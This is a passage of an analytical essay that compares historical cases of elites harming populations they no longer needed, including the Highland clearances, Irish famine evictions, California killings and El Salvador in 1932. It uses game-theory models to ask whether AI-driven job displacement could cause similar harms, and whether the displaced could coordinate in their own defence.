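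A landowner needed very little cooperation to evict people. Most small tenants had no lease, and he only had to get a writ from the local sheriff court. Landowners did not have to coordinate, because each could evict his own tenants even if his neighbours disapproved. Some landowners did disapprove of evictions, and a few went bankrupt feeding their tenants.

The courts did little to restrain landowners who evicted tenants. In 1814, an old woman died after an eviction in Sutherland. Prosecutors charged the estate's agent, Patrick Sellar, with culpable homicide, but the jury acquitted him. Cameron thinks a conviction might have changed the policy of many landowners. Tenants resisted more often than historians once believed, including over 600 people at Sollas in North Uist in 1849, but Devine considers effective and lasting protest rare before 1860. Parliament gave crofters security of tenure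 in 1886, after they had gained the vote.

Few Highlanders starved, whereas many Irish people did, and Devine (2023) makes this difference one of his main questions in *Climax of Clearance*. It arose partly because at most about 200,000 Highlanders were seriously at risk, few enough that charities and the government could feed them, and they mostly did. British elites were willing to pay for the survival of people they had no use for, at least when there were few of them, but not to let those people stay where they were.

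Historians also disagree about how much choice people had in leaving. Some describe the emigration before 1815 as a "people's clearance", in which tenants rejected the landowners' plans for them, while others stress coercion and fear. Devine describes the Highlands as already very poor and often short of food before the evictions began, so the clearances can't be blamed for all the hardship that followed, though this does little to excuse the landowners who took away the land these people lived on.

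### Ireland and the quarter-acre clause

The potato blight reached Ireland in 1845. More than a million people died in the famine that followed, according to UCC's *The Great Irish Famine*. Many landlords already believed they would earn more from a few large farms than from many small ones, and tenants with no potatoes couldn't pay rent.

In 1847 Parliament made Irish property owners responsible for most poor relief. The Irish MP William Gregory proposed denying relief, inside or outside the workhouse, to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre until they gave up the rest of their land. His supporters argued that relief was for people with nothing else to live on, and some also thought tiny farms were Ireland's curse. George Poulett Scrope, who opposed the clause, predicted a complete clearance of the small farmers. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Gregory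 replied that if it had that effect, "he did not see of what use such small farmers could possibly be". The home secretary admitted he had no estimate of how many people would have to choose between their land and relief. The clause passed by 117 votes to 7.

William Sharman Crawford, one of the seven, tried to repeal it a year later. According to Hansard, he complained that a destitute man who held too much land was "absolutely doomed" to starve, and that some tenants couldn't legally give up their land.

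The evictions rose suddenly at the end of 1847 and peaked in 1850. Ó Murchadha, in *Famine Clearances*, cites a moderate estimate that landlords permanently expelled about half a million people. Surviving records suggest at least 100,000 families, roughly the same number of people, but RTÉ's *That diabolical system* reports estimates of 250,000 families or more. The police kept no count until 1849, and many tenants left without a court order, so nobody can establish the true number.

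A great many people and institutions carried out these evictions separately, including aristocrats, shopkeepers, doctors, clergymen, Trinity College Dublin, and some politicians who condemned evictions in Parliament. They hired local men, known as crowbar brigades, to pull down the houses. Some tenants pulled down their own houses for a small payment.

The new taxes gave landlords a reason to evict tenants quickly, because they could avoid paying for a smallholding by getting rid of it. According to IrelandXO, an Irish family history site, many cleared the holdings worth less than £4 a year. But the people they evicted could still end up in a workhouse that other local landlords also had to pay for. Suppose ten landlords share the cost of a district's poor equally. Keeping a penniless family on its holding costs its landlord £4 a year, and keeping the family in the workhouse costs £10. A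 landlord who evicts one family saves £4 and pays £1 of the workhouse bill, so he gains £3. If all ten do the same, each pays £10 instead of £4.

The numbers are invented, but something like this seems to have happened. Ó Murchadha describes a "panicked scramble" in which many landlords cleared more land than they had meant to. Some estates had too few tenants left to farm them, and rents and land values fell. If the landlords had been able to agree on restraint, both they and their tenants would have been better off.

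Resistance was rare because hungry and sick people had little strength for it. Newspaper reports stopped some evictions, and tenants or their sympathisers murdered a few landlords. Reilly, a historian at Maynooth University, thinks there would have been many more evictions without laws that gave tenants some security. But the evictions did not largely end until 1854, by which time landlords had cleared much of the land they wanted.

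### California from 1846 to 1873

Landlords in Scotland and Ireland mostly wanted people to leave, but many settlers in California killed the Native people in their way. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease, hunger and forced removal caused many of the deaths, but Madley also counts at least 9,400 killings by non-Indians up to 1873, and the true number may be much higher.

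At first, Californians needed Native labour. Indians did most of the work on the cattle ranches and made up perhaps half of the gold miners in 1848. Then the gold rush brought in several hundred thousand people who could do the same work and wanted the land. Ranchers in the south went on using Indian labour, much of it forced. Los Angeles held auctions where employers could buy a week's work from Indians who had been arrested for drunkenness. But demand for workers did not guarantee their safety, because kidnappers sometimes killed parents to sell their children.

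By Madley's minimum counts, vigilantes killed about 6,460 California Indians, the US Army and its auxiliaries 1,680, and state militias 1,340. The vigilantes needed only a few neighbours with guns and a state that didn't stop them. California barred Indians from testifying against white people in criminal cases, so Indian witnesses couldn't help convict white vigilantes.

The militias needed more organisation, and the state paid for it. Between 1850 and 1861 they fought 24 campaigns, for which the legislature raised up to $1.51 million. That is about $1,100 for every killing Madley attributes to them, more than most workers then earned in a year. The settlers who wanted the land would probably not have paid this themselves. But the volunteers earned wages, the settlers got the land, and Congress later repaid the state much of the money, so taxpayers elsewhere in the country paid for much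 of the killing.

Madley argues that the militias also encouraged the vigilantes, by showing that the state would reward rather than punish people for killing Indians. Some historians, such as Gary Clayton Anderson, prefer to call these events ethnic cleansing rather than genocide, because they think the main aim was to take the land. This distinction matters less here than it does in law or in how people remember the victims, because either motive could lead people to kill a group they had no use for. A few army officers and employers protected Indians, but the killing declined mainly after settlers had taken most of the land and few Indians were left.

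### Why English parishes supported people without work

English landowners and farmers also had more workers than they could use, and paid to support them. From 1601 the law made each parish responsible for its own poor, and parishes taxed local property to fund relief. In 1802 and 1803 about 11% of the population received relief at some point. After the Napoleonic Wars, farms in the south and east had far too little work for everyone, especially in winter. Many parishes topped up low wages, gave men allowances linked to the price of bread, or sent them round the farms to do odd jobs. Spending on relief reached nearly £8 million in 1818, roughly 2% of national income.

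In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990), the economic historian George Boyer explains this partly by self-interest. Farmers needed the men again at harvest time and didn't want them to move to a town. Farmers who employed many labourers also tended to dominate the parish meetings that set the level of relief, while neighbours who employed nobody paid part of the bill. If Boyer is right, these workers were surplus only in winter, and the case shows less generosity than it seems to. But parishes also supported widows, orphans and the very old, whom farmers didn't need for the harvest.

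If the fund had been voluntary, each farmer could have left the others to pay for it. The parish tax solved this problem, since a farmer who refused to pay could lose his goods. A pauper whom the parish turned away could appeal to a magistrate, who could order the parish to help.

A landowner who owned nearly all of a parish sometimes kept his taxes down by refusing to build cottages or by demolishing them, so that labourers had to live in the next parish and walk to work. Historians disagree about how common this was. The practice was a mild version of what Irish landlords did for the same reason.

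Labourers were discontented even though parishes supported them. In 1830 they destroyed threshing machines across southern England because threshing by hand had been one of their few winter jobs. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported almost 500 to Australia. Parishes had supported people for more than two centuries, but in 1834 Parliament passed a harsher Poor Law that took much of that support away. By 1837 spending on relief had fallen to about £4 million.

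### El Salvador, where planters needed the victims

In January 1932, thousands of peasants in western El Salvador, many of them indigenous Pipil, rose against the landowners and the government. The Communist Party helped organise the revolt, which killed perhaps 100 people or fewer. The army regained control within days, but soldiers and civilian volunteers kept killing people for weeks. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from about 10,000 to more than 30,000, in a country of about 1.4 million. In some places soldiers shot men just for looking Indian or carrying a machete.

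These people picked the coffee that brought in more than 90% of the country's export earnings, and the revolt came during the harvest. Planters therefore had a strong reason to keep them alive, although the collapse of coffee prices had temporarily made their work less valuable. The planters couldn't run the plantations without workers, but they could replace the ones who were killed, because even the higher estimate of deaths is only about 2% of the population and there were plenty of poor people elsewhere in the country.

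The killers worked together out of fear. The planters thought they might lose their land and their lives, and General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, who had become president after a coup weeks earlier, needed allies. The army did most of the killing, while landowners and townspeople supplied money and volunteers. Afterwards the officers ran the government and the planters kept control of the coffee economy, an arrangement that lasted in some form until 1979.

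No outside power stopped the massacre. American, British and Canadian warships arrived off the coast, but Martínez told them he needed no help. Some planters seem to have vouched for workers they knew, but the killing mostly ended because the army thought it had crushed the revolt. El Salvador shows that rulers can kill people whose labour they need if they fear them enough.

### How many people does mass killing take?

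The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* (2004) that mass killing usually needs much less public support than people imagine. His cases include the Soviet Union, Cambodia, Nazi Germany and Guatemala, and he defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 50,000 civilians within five years. In his account, a small group of leaders chooses to kill because it seems the best way to reach some goal, such as taking land or defeating guerrillas. They need enough armed men to do it and they need everyone else not to interfere, but most people don't have to hate the victims or even approve of the killing.

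One of his reasons is that hatred between groups is common and mass killing is rare, so hatred can't be what sets off the killing. This does show that hatred isn't enough by itself. But prejudice can still make it easier to recruit killers, and it gives bystanders a reason to do nothing.

Rwanda may be the hardest case for Valentino's argument, because so many ordinary people took part. In 1994, members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Scott Straus, another political scientist, estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in attacks, or about 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men. A minority of these attackers did much of the killing. Even this genocide didn't require most Hutu men to participate.

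If the death toll was between 500,000 and 800,000, there was one attacker for every two to five victims. Many of the attackers used machetes and clubs, so the organisers needed crowds. When Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators, many said they had been afraid of what other Hutus would do to them if they refused. The organisers had made it dangerous for one man to refuse while his neighbours obeyed. Men with guns need fewer helpers, and in El Salvador an army of a few thousand killed at least 10,000 people.

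A mass killing requires only a small group at the top that stays together for long enough, not an agreement among all the rich or most of any class. History suggests that this isn't very difficult. Purges within elites often come too late to help the first victims.

### Which harms needed coordination?

| Case | What people did separately | What they did together | What the state provided |
|---|---|---|---|
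| Highlands | Evicted tenants and paid their fares | Lobbied for the 1803 Act and later for emigration schemes | Writs, police and cheap loans |
| Ireland | Evicted tenants and demolished houses | Passed the quarter-acre clause | Courts, police and the rules on relief |
| California | Killed people in small groups | Ran militia campaigns | Pay, and protection from prosecution |
| English parishes | Refused to house people who might need relief | Supported the poor | A compulsory tax |
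| El Salvador | Vouched for a few workers | Killed suspected rebels | The army |

The second column contains most of the evictions and most of the killings in California. The people responsible didn't need to trust one another or share the costs, but nearly all of them needed a state that would enforce their property rights or ignore their crimes. The third column includes the changes in the law, which usually needed a few active lobbyists and a parliament that didn't object. Only the organised killing required many people to act on a common plan, and there the state gave the orders and paid the wages. The English parishes had to coordinate in order to help, because people without work or land get nothing when nobody organises support.

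These cases show that elites have harmed people they did not need, and how many others had to help them do it. They can't show how likely such harm is, because historians have written far less about unneeded people whom the powerful left alone.

In all of these cases, someone still needed the population's labour. Highland landlords could do without crofters, but Britain needed workers in its factories and colonies, and many of the evicted people found jobs there. Mass displacement by automation would leave nowhere to send people for work, which would remove the main alternative to supporting them or letting them die.

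Most of the victims were also outsiders to the people who harmed them. Highlanders spoke Gaelic, most of the evicted Irish were Catholic, and Californians and Salvadorans chose their victims by race. The English paupers were mostly neighbours of the people who supported them and had a legal claim on the parish where they lived. Displaced people with ties to the rich might fare more like the English poor. But the Irish landlords who evicted Catholics lived under the same parliament as their tenants, and some were Catholic themselves. Being a fellow citizen, or even a fellow Catholic, did little to protect tenants once supporting them cost more than evicting them.

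## Can the displaced be harmed without anyone coordinating?

During the Irish famine, landlords evicted more tenants than was good for them as a group, because each could leave part of the cost to his neighbours. Companies that replace workers with machines could do something similar without an agreement, and in some cases an agreement would prevent it.

### Ten companies and their customers

Suppose ten equal companies sell to the people they employ. Each pays its workers 70, and the workers spend 60 of that on the ten companies' products. Machines could do the same work for 40. A company that automates saves 30, but total sales fall by 60 because its former workers have nothing to spend. The company loses only a tenth of those sales, or 6, so it gains 24. The other nine lose 6 each.

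| Other companies that automate | This company keeps its workers | This company automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 |
| Four | −24 | 0 |
| All nine | −54 | −30 |

Each company is 24 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each ends up 30 worse off than if none had, a total loss of 300. Even an owner who foresees this does better to automate, because a company that holds back while the others automate loses 54 instead of 30.

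A single company that owned the whole market would keep its workers, because it would lose 60 in sales for every 30 it saved by automating. Partial agreements achieve much less. If six of the ten companies promised to keep their workers and the other four automated, the six would lose 24 each and the four would gain 6 each. Any of the six could then gain 24 by breaking its promise.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) sets out the general model behind this example. In the basic version, all companies in an industry are identical, wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so companies may not automate them all. Suppose AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. In a market with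 many companies, each then automates twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profit.

Companies would still automate too much if wages fell or new companies entered the market. AI that produces more per task makes the problem worse, because each company also hopes to take customers from the others. Companies automate too little if dismissed workers soon find better-paid jobs, because automation then creates customers. But mass displacement means, by definition, that most of these workers wouldn't find such jobs.

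The owners in the example share their workers' interest in avoiding full automation only because the machines are fairly expensive. If the machines cost 5 instead of 40, each company would save 65 and lose 60 in sales when everyone automated. Each of the ten would gain 5, so the owners would dismiss all their workers even if they made the decision together.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, instead get a coordination game, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. They assume that a company with human staff earns more from each extra customer than an automated one does, perhaps because people can adapt the product or check it. Staff are then worth paying for in a large market but not in a small one. The market stays large if most companies keep their staff, because the staff spend their wages, but if most companies automate, it shrinks until none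 of them wants to rehire.

In that case, a temporary subsidy might be enough to make companies expect restraint from one another. But in Banerjee and Wang's central illustration, both outcomes are stable only when automation would replace between about 36% and 39% of a company's staff. Below that range every company keeps its staff, and above it every company automates. The figures illustrate the model and aren't estimates of a real economy. Still, mass displacement would lie far above the range, where companies are again trapped into automating, whatever they expect of one another.

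Companies could also share the remaining work by shortening everyone's hours. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that competition prevents this too, because each firm gains by using higher productivity to expand its output. His paper is preliminary and he wrote it with AI assistance, so it adds only a little support.

### Would companies protect their customers?

People often say that companies can't let the public become destitute, because somebody has to buy their products. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where this seems to be true. Its 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the owners buy 200 items in total, though the machines could produce 10,000.

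In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20. If workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and people buy only slightly more as goods get cheaper, output falls by almost half even though the economy could produce far more than before. Similar fears spread widely in 2026 after Citrini Research published an essay, which Fortune (2026) called viral, about "ghost GDP" and spiralling deflation.

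But companies face a collective action problem, because a fall in sales gives no single company a reason to support its customers. If one of the ten companies gave 100 to displaced people, they would spend about 86 of it on the ten companies' products, and the donor would get back less than 9 in sales. For the same reason, no company in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would voluntarily share its profits with workers.

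Companies also don't need displaced people as customers, because they can sell to the rich, to armies, to foreigners or to other companies building data centres. Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely, partly because owners would find new things to want, such as treatments that extend their lives, or would invest what they didn't spend. He adds that this is not a claim about welfare. An economy can grow quickly while most people in it lose their main source of income.

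The models give different results for how this outside spending affects workers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it raises every company's profits but leaves the gain from automating at 24. Owners could remove the trap in the example through their own spending only if they spent 60 on the industry's products for every 30 they saved, which they couldn't keep up. Banerjee and Wang find that enough outside demand can save jobs because a bigger market makes human staff more valuable, but only while customers will pay extra for what the staff add.

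Displaced people can't count on companies' need for customers to protect them. Even if companies collectively depend on these people's spending, each company leaves it to the others to provide the money. And if that spending isn't essential, companies can do without these people altogether.

### Would governments pay instead?

A government could free the ten companies from their trap by charging each one that automated 54, the amount its automation costs the other nine. It could also tax the machines' owners and support the people they dismissed. But governments compete with one another too, which could discourage either measure.

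Suppose two countries each have machines that earn 100 a year, and both tax the earnings at 40% to support displaced people. If one cuts its rate to 30% and half of the other's machines move there, it collects 45 and the other collects 20. If both cut, no machines move and each collects 30 instead of 40. Even if both governments care about displaced people, they end up with a quarter less to spend on them. If machines move only for a difference of at least ten points, neither country gains by cutting further, because a cut to 20% would bring in 20% of 150, the same 30 it already collects.

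How far countries undercut each other's taxes depends on how easily the taxed income can move. Across OECD countries, the average headline tax rate on company profits fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% two decades later. Revenue held up much better, partly because governments removed exemptions and profits grew. Companies move profits on paper more readily than they move factories. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries into tax havens.

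Taxes also affect how much personal wealth people declare, though people often move less than the changes in declared wealth suggest. Marius Brülhart and his colleagues studied Switzerland, where each canton sets its own wealth tax. When a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, a very large cut by Swiss standards, declared wealth there rose by at least 43% after six years. Only about a quarter of the increase came from people moving, and much of the rest probably came from people hiding less wealth. California's experience before its billionaire tax vote suggests that a few very rich people may move more readily.

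AI might make the race harder to stop, because a company can buy automated work from a data centre in another country. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if one country taxed automation on its own, it could drive the automation abroad. They suggest that countries act together or impose border charges like those some governments use for carbon. But data centres need a great deal of power and are expensive to move once built, and land can't move, so a government that taxed land and electricity would lose less of its tax base to other countries.

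Governments have managed some joint action. More than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups, which include most of the leading AI companies, from its main rules. If owners received all the income in a world ten times richer than today's, a 15% tax on it would easily pay everyone $10,000 a year, but at today's output it would raise far too little. The revenue would go first to the countries where the profits were, so a country with many displaced people and no machines would depend on other countries' generosity.

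### Gradual disempowerment

Competition between companies and between governments might also weaken the institutions that could correct the damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no person or AI system tried to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions useful to themselves. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other works without anyone intending it, because businesses and states depend on people's work. The researchers think we underestimate the second because nobody has ever seen an advanced society without it.

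Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages and then much of their influence over what companies produce. The state would also need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is the concern behind the "intelligence curse". In culture, an ideology that ruined its believers used to run short of people to spread it. AI systems could keep writing, recommending and repeating such ideas for as long as somebody ran them, whatever happened to the believers.

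When workers lose jobs to automation, further losses become harder to prevent. A company that replaces its staff has more money to lobby for weaker rules on automation and to advertise the change as natural or desirable. It also has fewer employees who might object to how it uses that money. A politician who resists the lobbying may lose to one who accepts the company's help.

Repairing one institution can put more strain on another. If the state taxes machines and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem, but people then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They don't treat it as a reason to leave people without money, but it does mean that the income can't be more secure than the political system that pays it.

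Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities in a very rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

### Would people notice and stop it?

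Imas expects political pressure to produce more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public investment fund before the economy began to shrink. Governments spent enormous sums within weeks when COVID-19 put people out of work. But Imas also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that gradual job losses may be politically worse than sudden ones. His example was American telephone operators, whom companies replaced over about 20 years after 1920. Most of them found other work at lower pay, and the losses never looked like an emergency.

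The three institutions might also restrain one another, as states now regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. This is a fair argument, although many governments eventually restricted smoking severely despite opposition from a rich industry.

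Some institutions have also kept treating people well after needing them less. Norway didn't become a worse democracy when it found oil, and welfare spending grew in rich countries after they stopped drafting soldiers. These cases are a problem for the theory, because they suggest that votes and habits protect people to some extent by themselves. But they are limited evidence, since nearly all of the people involved could still withhold their labour. That makes the theory hard to test too, because its most alarming predictions are about conditions that have never existed.

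Giving each person a trustworthy, obedient AI assistant would not by itself prevent the problem. Better advice would help people see a danger coming, but an honest assistant would tell each of the ten owners that he gains 24 by automating. Even if it explained the trap perfectly, it could not make the other nine hold back. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough.

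### Could displaced people work for one another?

Displaced people could still grow food, build houses, teach and look after each other. If the owners of the machines didn't want to trade with them, the displaced could trade among themselves, as people did before the machines existed. On this argument, nobody has to become poorer than they are now just because somebody else has become much richer.

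Patel raised one difficulty in his interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell. Machine businesses can buy from one another without hiring people, but people will want some of what the machines make, so money would flow out of the human economy. If a community spent 30% of its income on machine-made goods and sold nothing in return, 100 in cash would fall to 17 after five rounds of spending.

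This would limit what the community could import, but the teacher and the farmer could still trade by keeping accounts with each other or issuing a local currency. That currency would stop leaving the community once outsiders stopped accepting it. The community would then have to do without machine-made medicines or solar panels unless it could sell something to outsiders.

Displaced people might be able to sell services that the rich prefer to buy from a person. Imas described an experiment in which people paid more for a one-off art print made by a human than for one made by an AI. The price of the human version fell a lot when buyers knew there were 500 copies, so people seem to value a connection with the artist more than human work in general. Trammell expects spending on such things to remain a tiny part of the economy. He pointed out that as societies became richer than the Mongolia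 of centuries ago, they didn't spend most of their new wealth on singers, because there were so many new goods to buy.

Land is a more serious problem than money. Suppose a family grows food worth 5,000 a year on a field, and a company wants the field for solar panels to power its data centre. The family farms equally well in every row of the table.

| Rent the company would pay | If the family rents the field | If the family owns the field |
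|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Pays 1,000 and keeps 4,000 | Keeps 5,000 |
| 4,000 | Pays 4,000 and keeps 1,000 | Keeps 5,000 |
| 8,000 | Can't pay, and loses the field | Can let the field for 8,000 |

The tenants lose their living because somebody else has found a more profitable use for the land, as Highland tenants did when sheep farmers offered higher rents. The company doesn't have to wish them harm or even know that they exist. The owners of the field gain, but perhaps less than it seems. If every field rented for 8,000, the food from one field would have to sell for at least 8,000 to cover the rent, unless machines could grow more on the same land. The owning family could then just about afford to buy what it used to grow.

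An owner who refused every offer could still come under financial pressure. If investors want a 5% return, a field that rents for 8,000 a year is worth about 160,000. A 1% property tax would then take 1,600 a year, almost a third of the value of what the family grows. The same bidding could raise the price of the fuel, fertiliser and water the farm needs. Kulveit and colleagues add that once people are a small part of the market, companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

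More than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, and most of them own no farmland. A separate economy could therefore support displaced people only if they acquired land or already owned enough between them. They would also need courts and police to defend their title if a richer buyer wanted the land, because title alone might not protect them, just as it did not protect the Cherokee in Georgia.

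The argument for a separate economy is right that people who lose their jobs may still be able to support themselves. But it depends on displaced people keeping the land that powerful people would have the most reason to want and the legal protection they would have the most reason to ignore. Anyone who kept both would be much better off than most people in this scenario.

### Harms that nobody has to plan

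Besides neglect, displaced people can lose much of their income through separate decisions, because parliaments in competing countries may each cut benefits they can no longer fund. Their rights are a little safer, because somebody has to propose removing them and win a vote, but people might keep the right to vote while elections decided less and less. Tenants can lose their homes and farms one at a time as rents rise, but taking property from owners who won't sell, or confining people, requires a government to act.

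People who lost their wages, then their benefits and then their land could starve in large numbers without any official or owner having chosen that result. Deliberate killing, by contrast, still needs someone to give the order and someone, or something, to carry it out.

A proof that elites can't conspire wouldn't rule out any of these unplanned harms, and it might make some of them more likely. Such a proof would probably show that each conspirator gains by breaking the agreement and leaving the burden to the others. The same incentive would lead the ten companies to break a promise to keep their workers, and two governments to break a promise not to undercut each other's taxes.

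## Can the displaced and their allies coordinate in their own defence?

Displaced people who wanted to prevent these harms would have to coordinate too, and each would be tempted to let others take the risks. They would also need allies. The moderately rich are the obvious candidates because they would still have money and something to lose, but a ruler could try to buy their silence with part of what he took from the displaced.

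### Why a wronged group may get no help

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, modelled this situation with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can respect the rights of both groups or violate the rights of one or both, and each group then decides whether to resist. Resistance is costly, and the ruler falls only if both groups resist. If he wrongs just one group, he can share the proceeds with the other.

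Suppose each group starts with 10 and the ruler with 5. He takes 6 from the displaced, keeps 4 and gives 2 to the moderately rich. Any group that resists loses 1, and if both resist, the 6 goes back to the displaced. These invented numbers follow the model's logic. Each cell shows what the displaced end up with, followed by what the moderately rich end up with.

| | Moderately rich resist | Moderately rich acquiesce |
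|---|---|---|
| Displaced resist | 9, 9 | 3, 12 |
| Displaced acquiesce | 4, 11 | 4, 12 |

The moderately rich do better by acquiescing, whatever the displaced do. The displaced can see this, so they don't waste 1 on resisting alone. The ruler ends up with 9 instead of 5, and neither group can do better by changing its choice alone. If he took 6 from both groups, both would gain by resisting together, but each would still need to believe the other would join in.

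The groups can do better if the game repeats every year. The moderately rich might then help the displaced so that the displaced will help them later. Helping leaves them 3 worse off this year. If they refuse and the alliance collapses, the ruler can pick a new victim each year. If *v* is the chance that he picks the moderately rich, they would get an average of 12 − 8*v* a year instead of 10, so the collapse hurts them only if *v* is above 25%. If they discount future income at 5% a year, helping is worthwhile only if *v* is above about 27%.

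The alliance depends on a version of the fear of being next, and landlords who think they have a 5% chance of being the victim would rather take the bribe. It also depends on the displaced being able to help landlords in return. If automation had made resistance by the displaced useless, landlords would gain nothing by helping them. If the ruler had enough obedient weapons, he might survive even if both groups resisted.

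### Agreeing on when to resist

Groups that are willing to resist together still have to agree on what counts as a violation. Landlords might see a 10% cut in benefits as ordinary budgeting, while recipients see it as a violation. Weingast argues that a constitution can solve this by defining limits that both groups recognise, so that each knows when the other will act.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to law in general. They argue that law doesn't need a powerful state to enforce it if ordinary people punish offenders themselves, for example by refusing to deal with them. People will do this only if they expect others to join them, so the rules have to be clear, public and stable. "Nobody may lose their home without a court hearing" would work better as a signal to resist than "everyone has a right to dignity", because people could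 easily agree on whether a hearing had taken place.

Weingast's main historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II purged the Whigs from town governments, and their Tory rivals mostly let him. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and in 1689 Parliament's Bill of Rights declared it illegal for a monarch to suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disliked each other, but a king who broke any of these rules would now alarm both. The parties had needed a foreign army to remove James, and nearly everyone who made the settlement owned property.

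Laboratory experiments suggest that communication helps. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) had people play a version of Weingast's game. The leader left both followers alone only 7% of the time when the followers couldn't communicate, and between 25% and 37% of the time when they could send each other non-binding messages. In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2014) found that repeating the game was far from enough by itself and that communication was critical. The results were much the same when they replaced each player with a small group. However, participants didn't risk prison, and leaders in the 2007 experiment still wronged somebody in most games.

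### Why elites gave people the vote

Britain's rulers gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century, although those men were likely to vote for higher taxes on the rich. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson think the elite did this to avoid a revolution, and gave people votes rather than money because people wouldn't have believed a promise of money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this commitment problem at length when it explained the Nobel prize in economics that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

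Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) models a society in which a rich minority rules a poor majority, and their 2006 book develops the model further. In some years the poor can revolt, perhaps because of a recession or a lost war, and in other years a revolt would be hopeless. A revolt destroys part of the economy and gives the poor what is left. The elite can prevent a revolt by paying the poor, but it will stop paying as soon as the danger has passed. It can instead give them the vote, which lets them set the taxes themselves.

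Suppose average income is 100 a year and the poor, who are 80% of the population, earn 40 each. The highest workable tax would raise their income to 64. A revolt would destroy more than half the economy but leave the poor with 55 each. The table shows what each option is worth to a poor person as a steady yearly income, assuming they value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

| Chance each year that a revolt is possible | Revolt now | Payments only when a revolt is possible | The vote |
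|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55 | 60 | 64 |
| 20% | 55 | 47 | 64 |
| 0% | 55 | 42 | 64 |

In the first row, the threat of revolt returns so often that payments are enough to prevent one. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without giving its people much power, while the elites of Britain and France faced weaker labour movements and extended the vote. In the second row, the poor expect the payments to stop soon, so only extending the vote prevents a revolt.

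With these numbers, the switch comes at about 58%. The exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, because Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, the correction concerns the proposition about when elites choose votes over payments.

The last row describes people who can revolt now but know they will never be able to again. People who see mass displacement coming could be in this position. A promise of future payments is worth the least to them, so they should demand something the elite can't take back. Once the threat of revolt has gone, the elite in the model neither pays nor extends the vote. People in dictatorships would therefore lose the most by waiting.

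The figure of 64 also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* drops this assumption. Democracy costs the rich money, so they have a reason to stage a coup, and very unequal countries are less likely to remain democratic. In the example, a rich person earns 340 without taxes and keeps 244 in a democracy, so he could gain 96 a year from a successful coup. The prospect of strikes and resistance afterwards helps discourage coups. If automation removed that prospect, people who already had the vote might find it harder to keep.

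The model makes revolution look easier than it is because it treats all the poor as one player. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by arguing that a revolutionary government could deny the spoils to anyone who stayed at home. They acknowledge that each poor person might still stay at home because he expects everyone else to, but they leave this problem out of the model.

### Or did elites have their own reasons?

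The timing of reform in Britain fits the idea that fear of revolution drove it. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In the 1850s, when the country was calmer, the House of Commons was largely hostile to further reform. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, and a year later an Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany also showed rulers in neighbouring countries what might happen to them. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after those revolutions.

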